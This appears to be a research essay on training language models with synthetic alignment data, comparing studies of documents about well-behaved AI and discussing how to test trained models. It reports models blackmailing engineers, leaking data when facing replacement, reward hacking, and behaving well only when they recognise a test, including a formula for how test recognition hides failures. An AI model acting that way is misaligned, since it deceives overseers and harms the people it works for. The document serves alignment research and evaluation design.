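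This account fits most of the results, but it doesn't explain why misalignment barely rose in the preference training, or why the owl preference faded more slowly in later generations. The fairness gap also widened with restarts, perhaps because biased data can widen it on their own. A direct test would repeat the self-distillation experiment but train a fresh copy of the original model in each round. If compliance still rose to near 94%, the account would be wrong.

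### Choices for a developer

Keeping the original human-written examples in every round is the best-supported precaution. New examples written by careful people are better still, especially for cases the last model got wrong. The developer should record the source and round of every example, since otherwise nobody can later give the human-written ones more weight or remove a bad batch.

Restarting from the base model takes more compute than continuing from the latest version, but in preference training it removed nearly all of the growth. Restarting doesn't clean the data, so biases and hidden traits can still pass to the new model. It also helps only if the base model is sound.

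Nobody has established how many rounds are safe. If a generator has passed its tests, drawing more examples from it is safer than generating the next set with a model trained on its output. When several rounds are unavoidable, the developer should especially limit those that reward the latest model's style or apply the same cue each time.

Rare cases need their own quotas. If the developer asks for at least 50 payroll-folder examples in every round, chance can't eliminate them, though their quality can still decline. People should therefore read some examples of each rare kind every round, and the developer should test the new learner on a fixed set of rare cases kept out of training.

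Developers should compare each round's safety test results with the original model's as well as the previous round's. If compliance with harmful requests rises by 2 percentage points a round, a test on a few hundred requests will probably miss each increase, but the total after ten rounds is 20 points.

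## Testing the trained model outside the synthetic data

Good training data doesn't guarantee good behaviour, so the developer also has to test the trained model. A model may pass a test only because it was trained on similar examples, so the tests should differ from the training data in known ways.

Suppose a developer trains a model on chats in which users ask for advice about deleting files. The developer could then test the model on situations increasingly different from those chats.

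| Test | What is new |
|---|---|
| A chat about deleting holiday photos | The details |
| A chat about cancelling a supplier's contract | The subject |
| An agent has to free disk space and finds a payroll folder | The model acts instead of advising |
| The same task, with a manager who keeps telling the agent to hurry | Sustained pressure |
| A real task, replayed up to the moment of decision | Nobody invented the situation |

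If the pass rate drops sharply from one row to the next, the developer knows which change the training failed to prepare the model for.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes four tests of Gemini 3 Flash after training on synthetic documents and single-turn advice chats. In one, another model played a therapy client with delusions and tried to get Gemini to confirm them. In two others, Gemini had tools and faced either pressure to meet a target or a threat to its autonomy. In the last, an auditor model had five turns to get Gemini to violate a particular trait and could change its approach between turns. Training on the chats improved results on all four tests, and training on the documents improved results on most of them.

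A test that differs greatly from the synthetic data can also mislead. Google DeepMind's synthetic chats contained no tool calls, and some models trained on them became worse at using tools. If the misconduct being tested requires a tool, a model that can no longer use that tool can seem to be choosing not to misbehave. Each safety test therefore needs a harmless version of the same task to check that the model can still do it.

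### Independent tests and matched controls

The tests shouldn't all come from the generator. If it fails to account for the fact that deleting a folder also deletes the synchronised copy, its tests will omit that mistake, just as its training examples do. Records of past incidents and people who do the work can supply cases that the generator would miss.

Real conversations make an even better test. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) includes a test built from anonymised ChatGPT conversations, collected at points where models tended to deceive the user. The model under test wrote the next reply, and another model searched its reasoning for deception. Because the researchers picked difficult moments, the test is good for comparing models but doesn't measure how often they deceive users in ordinary use.

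The developer also needs a control model, because further training can change a score whatever the text is about. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) measured how much compassion Llama 3.1 8B showed in questions about animals. Ordinary instruction data raised the base model's score from 10.2% to between 17% and 20%. To test synthetic documents about animal welfare, the study trained a control on documents about urban density from the same pipeline. The animal welfare model scored 55.7% and the control 44.8%, so about 11 points came from the subject matter.

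### Why a test close to the training data can mislead

Training examples usually fit more than one rule. An agent trained on a thousand examples of declining to blackmail an engineer may have learned not to harm people for its own ends, or only not to use compromising emails. It would get a perfect score on new blackmail scenarios with either rule. Giving it a chance to falsify a log can show which rule it learned.

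Li and colleagues demonstrated this ambiguity with two Llama models. They first trained one on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a fondness for American things. They then fine-tuned both models on identical chats that expressed these preferences. A test about cheese could not have distinguished the two models, but the first went on to prefer cheaper options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture.

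Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of all situations, and one situation in a hundred offers a chance to blackmail someone. If training eliminates the blackmail and changes nothing else, the blackmail score falls from 20% to zero, but the overall rate falls only to 19.8%. The developer also can no longer use the blackmail test to detect the underlying fault. Kutasov and colleagues give this as a reason to avoid training on near-copies of a test. Training on their honeypot data, which was a near-copy of this kind, did not improve the results of a broader automated audit.

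Asking a model about its values is an especially weak test. Google DeepMind's early document-trained models got better at listing the intended traits before they reliably showed them in conversation.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports a more serious gap. Learning to reward hack, which means exploiting flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task, can cause emergent misalignment. Hoping to prevent this, Jose and Stastny first trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The models then spoke of it more favourably, but they still became strongly misaligned after reinforcement learning (training that rewards high-scoring behaviour) taught them to hack. Presenting the hacking as acceptable during reinforcement learning did prevent the misalignment. Jose and Stastny conclude that training on documents can add new associations predictably but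 does not easily override existing ones.

### Three studies of documents about well-behaved AI

Synthetic document training is a good place to apply these principles because three prominent studies seem to disagree about whether it works. All three start from the idea that a model learns from its training text how AI systems are expected to behave, and then behaves that way.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tested them on 4,174 short scenarios, each with a good and a bad option. For each of 2,671 scenarios, they had other models write about 2,800 documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which an AI in a similar situation chose well. Adding these documents, which made up about 1% of the training text, cut bad choices from 45% to 9%.

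They wrote no documents for the other 1,503 scenarios, which came from a textbook on AI safety. Bad choices there fell from 40% to 6%, so the model hadn't just memorised answers. But these scenarios had the same two-option format as the first set and similar themes. Removing discussion of AI from the training text helped less, lowering the rates on the two sets to 31% and 22%.

The advantage remained after chat fine-tuning and preference training. With a system prompt for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on the added documents chose badly 9% of the time on the first set of scenarios, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

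OpenAI added the same kind of documents to a model similar to o4-mini during midtraining, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning. One version trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then trained on reasoning tasks such as mathematics and coding, with no safety training.

On the scenarios from Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller and all three scored well. In chat tests, the two document-trained models mostly performed alike, and at least as well as the third. In agent tests, the models did not differ significantly on average. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI even scored highest on a test of concern for human well-being.

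OpenAI suggests that training on text about misconduct of any kind may make the subject more salient to the model, so that later training can correct misconduct more easily. Similarly, Tice and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning, their model trained on documents about bad AI made bad choices less often than the ordinary model. However, OpenAI had no model trained on neutral documents, so its experiment can't separate the effect of salience from that of extra text.

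Anthropic got a much better result in agent tests when Kutasov and colleagues trained on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI characters who behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In another experiment with smaller models, the improvement persisted through reinforcement learning.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI | Kutasov and colleagues |
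|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | AI systems choosing well in test-like scenarios | The same kind | Claude's constitution, and stories about good AI |
| Amount | 5.5 billion tokens | 340 million tokens | Stories alone helped at 14 million tokens |
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch | Similar to o4-mini | Claude Sonnet and Haiku models |
| Later training | Chat and preference training, partly on safety | Reasoning, with no safety training | Chat fine-tuning, then harmlessness training in some runs |
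| Main tests | Two-option questions | Questions, chats and agent tasks | Agent scenarios and automated audits |
| Result | Bad choices fell from 45% to 9% | A small effect near the data, none on average in agent tests | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% |

### What could explain the conflict

Comparing similar tests removes part of the conflict. OpenAI found an effect on two-option questions, and so did Tice and colleagues, who ran no agent tests because their models weren't capable enough. The remaining conflict is between OpenAI's agent results and Anthropic's.

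The amount of text probably doesn't explain it. Tice and colleagues tried adding only 500 million tokens of documents at the end of pre-training. After fine-tuning, that model chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had received over ten times as much throughout pre-training. Anthropic's smallest set of stories was also far smaller than OpenAI's dataset. A model that goes through long reasoning training might still need more text.

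The content of the documents is a better candidate. The documents OpenAI used describe various fictional AI systems, which the learner may not connect with itself. Many of Anthropic's discuss Claude by name and explain why it acts as it does. Names seem to matter, since Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a research-sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI a different name. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also got more compassionate answers from models trained on documents that attributed compassion to AI assistants than from models trained on documents that praised animal welfare without mentioning AI.

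Later training is the other strong candidate explanation. Anthropic's reinforcement learning used tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to math and coding problems. The documents' effect may last through training like Anthropic's but not through training like OpenAI's.

Even mild later training can remove the advantage of training on documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared a model trained on animal welfare documents with one trained on question-and-answer examples on the same theme. The first initially scored 76.8% and the second 40.4%, though the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens. After further training on 5,000 ordinary instruction examples, the models scored 52.2% and 51.7%. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the order of training matters, because they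 started with a model that already followed instructions, while Tice and colleagues started with a base model. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) also calls the evidence on robustness to later training mixed.

The starting point may also have mattered, because Anthropic's baseline blackmailed 65% of the time and so had plenty of room to improve. In OpenAI's blackmail test, the model trained on documents about good AI did best, which agrees with Anthropic's result. An average over many agent tests can hide an improvement in one of them.

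One experiment could separate most of these explanations. Researchers would train copies of a single base model on one of four data sets: the scenarios OpenAI used; constitutional documents and stories about a named assistant; equally long documents about AI that involve no ethical choices; or no extra documents. Each copy would then get reasoning training, either alone or with harmlessness training. Repeating each combination three times would take 24 runs, and researchers would use the same agent tests for all of them.

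If the constitutional documents work better than the neutral ones even after reasoning training alone, their content explains most of the conflict. If they work better only when harmlessness training follows, the later training explains most of it. If the neutral documents work just as well, the constitutional documents' ethical content wasn't responsible for the gains. If no copy trained on documents does better than the copy trained without them, Anthropic's result probably depended on its own models or tests.

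### Two methods that prepare a model for later training

The cheese experiment used Model Spec Midtraining, which trains a model on documents explaining its intended values before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues tested the method on email agents that discover they may be replaced and have a chance to leak company data or endanger an employee. These tests were very different from the fine-tuning examples, which were single-turn chats.

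| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct before training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on chats with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Neither stage alone came close to the combined result. This supports the view that the documents mainly affect what a model learns from later examples, and OpenAI's models had no later safety examples to learn from. But the advantage of adding the documents can vanish when later training is heavy. With up to 80,000 fine-tuning examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 reached nearly zero misconduct without them. When both versions score nearly zero, the test can't show whether a difference remains, so Li and colleagues call for harder tests.

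They also compared ways of writing the values down. Models trained on bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5, this happened in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with explanations of the values behind the rules.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) start much earlier, in pre-training. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, they had a generator read part of an ordinary web document and comment on it in the first person, guided by a constitution. They added these comments, which averaged 53 tokens, to about a tenth of the pre-training documents. Fine-tuning then taught the model to answer users in the same voice.

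The researchers tested the models on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the comments from the start chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than an ordinary model. Adding the same comments only at the end of pre-training brought no improvement. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model and a fifth as much text, including the comments early reduced risky choices by only about 2 percentage points, so a small pilot would have missed most of the effect.

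This seems to contradict Tice and colleagues, who found that late documents worked nearly as well as early ones. But their questions closely resembled their documents, while the dilemmas here were less like the comments. On jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), late comments worked at least as well as early ones. Late training may be enough for behaviour close to the data, while broader values may need an earlier start. Two studies with different methods aren't enough to establish this.

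As a control in their smaller experiments, Minder and colleagues replaced the comments with summaries of the documents. The resulting model followed the constitution about as well as an ordinary model, so the extra text alone didn't produce the gain.

The gain on the dilemmas also depended on fine-tuning with answers in the persona's voice, and it shrank with further training. Training on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened the model's values and raised the success rate of direct harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples prevented most of the damage. *Beyond Safe Data* reports that a related method, which inserts regular safety reflections, did make models more resistant to fine-tuning attacks.

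Minder and colleagues measured the probability their models gave to each option, not what the models did as agents. They also didn't try reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's effect mostly disappeared after training that included it.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may notice that it is in a test and behave well only there. Let p be its failure rate when it doesn't recognise a test, and r the share of tests it recognises. If it always behaves well in those, then

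measured failure rate = (1 − r) × p

With p = 10% and r = 50%, the measured rate is 5%. If new training data raises r to 90% and leaves p unchanged, the measured rate falls to 1%, but the model is no safer in real use.

Documents about AI safety could have this effect, since many of them describe monitoring and tests. For example, one document that OpenAI used is about an AI monitor that reviews another AI's code. OpenAI acknowledges that its experiment didn't control for this effect, and the other document studies didn't rule it out either.

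This objection matters less for the 6.9-billion-parameter models than for Claude or Gemini, because small models probably can't recognise tests reliably. Models that do recognise a test also don't always behave better, as Anthropic's reconstruction of a security incident showed, so a test can overstate a model's faults as well as understate them.

Developers can make a model less likely to recognise a test by making the test more realistic. Google DeepMind used automated realism checks at the start of each audit, and OpenAI replayed conversations that began as real ones. A developer can also run each scenario in a realistic and an obviously artificial version. If the model behaves much better in the artificial one, its other test scores are probably too good. Similar results in both are weaker evidence that the scores are accurate, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests.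 Reading the model's reasoning helps only when the model writes down that it suspects a test.

### Learners that recognise fabricated documents

A capable model might also recognise the training documents as fabricated. *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, an online essay that calls its argument speculative, points out that no other text in the training data refers to these invented articles. It also cites evidence that models learn to give less weight to low-quality documents. A model that recognised the fabrication might conclude that its makers had tried to deceive it, and come to distrust them.

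Commenters on the essay doubt this. One cites Slocum and colleagues (2025), who found that how reliable a document's source seemed made little difference to how well such training worked. Another argues that a model in pre-training isn't yet aware of its situation, so the documents can take effect before it could object. Several favour telling the model that the documents are synthetic and what they are for.

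The essay replies that Slocum and colleagues used about 20 million tokens, while Tice and colleagues generated about 11 billion. Slocum and colleagues also found that implanted beliefs were brittle when they contradicted basic knowledge of the world. Discussing Model Spec Midtraining, Li and colleagues accept that a capable model might later work out which documents were synthetic, and suggest making such documents more realistic and diverse.

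More realistic documents are harder to recognise as synthetic, but they might also cause more distrust if the model does recognise them. Telling the model that the documents are synthetic avoids that risk. Anthropic's plainly fictional stories still reduced misconduct, which is some evidence that this openness doesn't ruin the effect. To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same documents, label the documents as synthetic for one copy, and compare how both behave and what they say about their developer. They would have to repeat the test as models improve, since the objection is mainly about more capable ones.

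### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The upper bound is therefore about 3/n. A single failure raises it to about 4.7/n.

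| Trials | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.016% |

These bounds apply only to situations like the ones in the test. For example, a developer who draws 3,000 trials from chats learns nothing about how the model handles payroll folders.

The trials may also be less independent than they look. If 300 trials consist of 10 scenarios sampled 30 times each, and the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the developer effectively has 10 trials. The upper bound is then 26%, not 1%, so adding new scenarios is more informative than resampling old ones.

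Missed failures weaken the bound too. If the judge catches only 60% of failures, the bound becomes 3/(0.6n), or 5/n, so 300 apparently clean trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1.7%. If the model also recognises half of the tests and behaves well in those, the bound for real use doubles to 3.3%.

A test can become almost worthless for measuring a model's failure rate if the developer also uses it to choose between models. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and runs 100 trials on each. Each version has a 37% chance of showing no failures, so at least one almost certainly will. As with trusted labels, the developer should hold back some tests when choosing a version and use only those to measure the failure rate.

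Whether a bound on the failure rate is low enough depends on how people will use the model. At a million agent tasks a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures a day, which may be tolerable for clumsy refusals but not for destroyed payroll records. Attackers search for the rare prompt that works and reuse it, rather than picking requests at random, so the developer also needs testers who actively look for failures.
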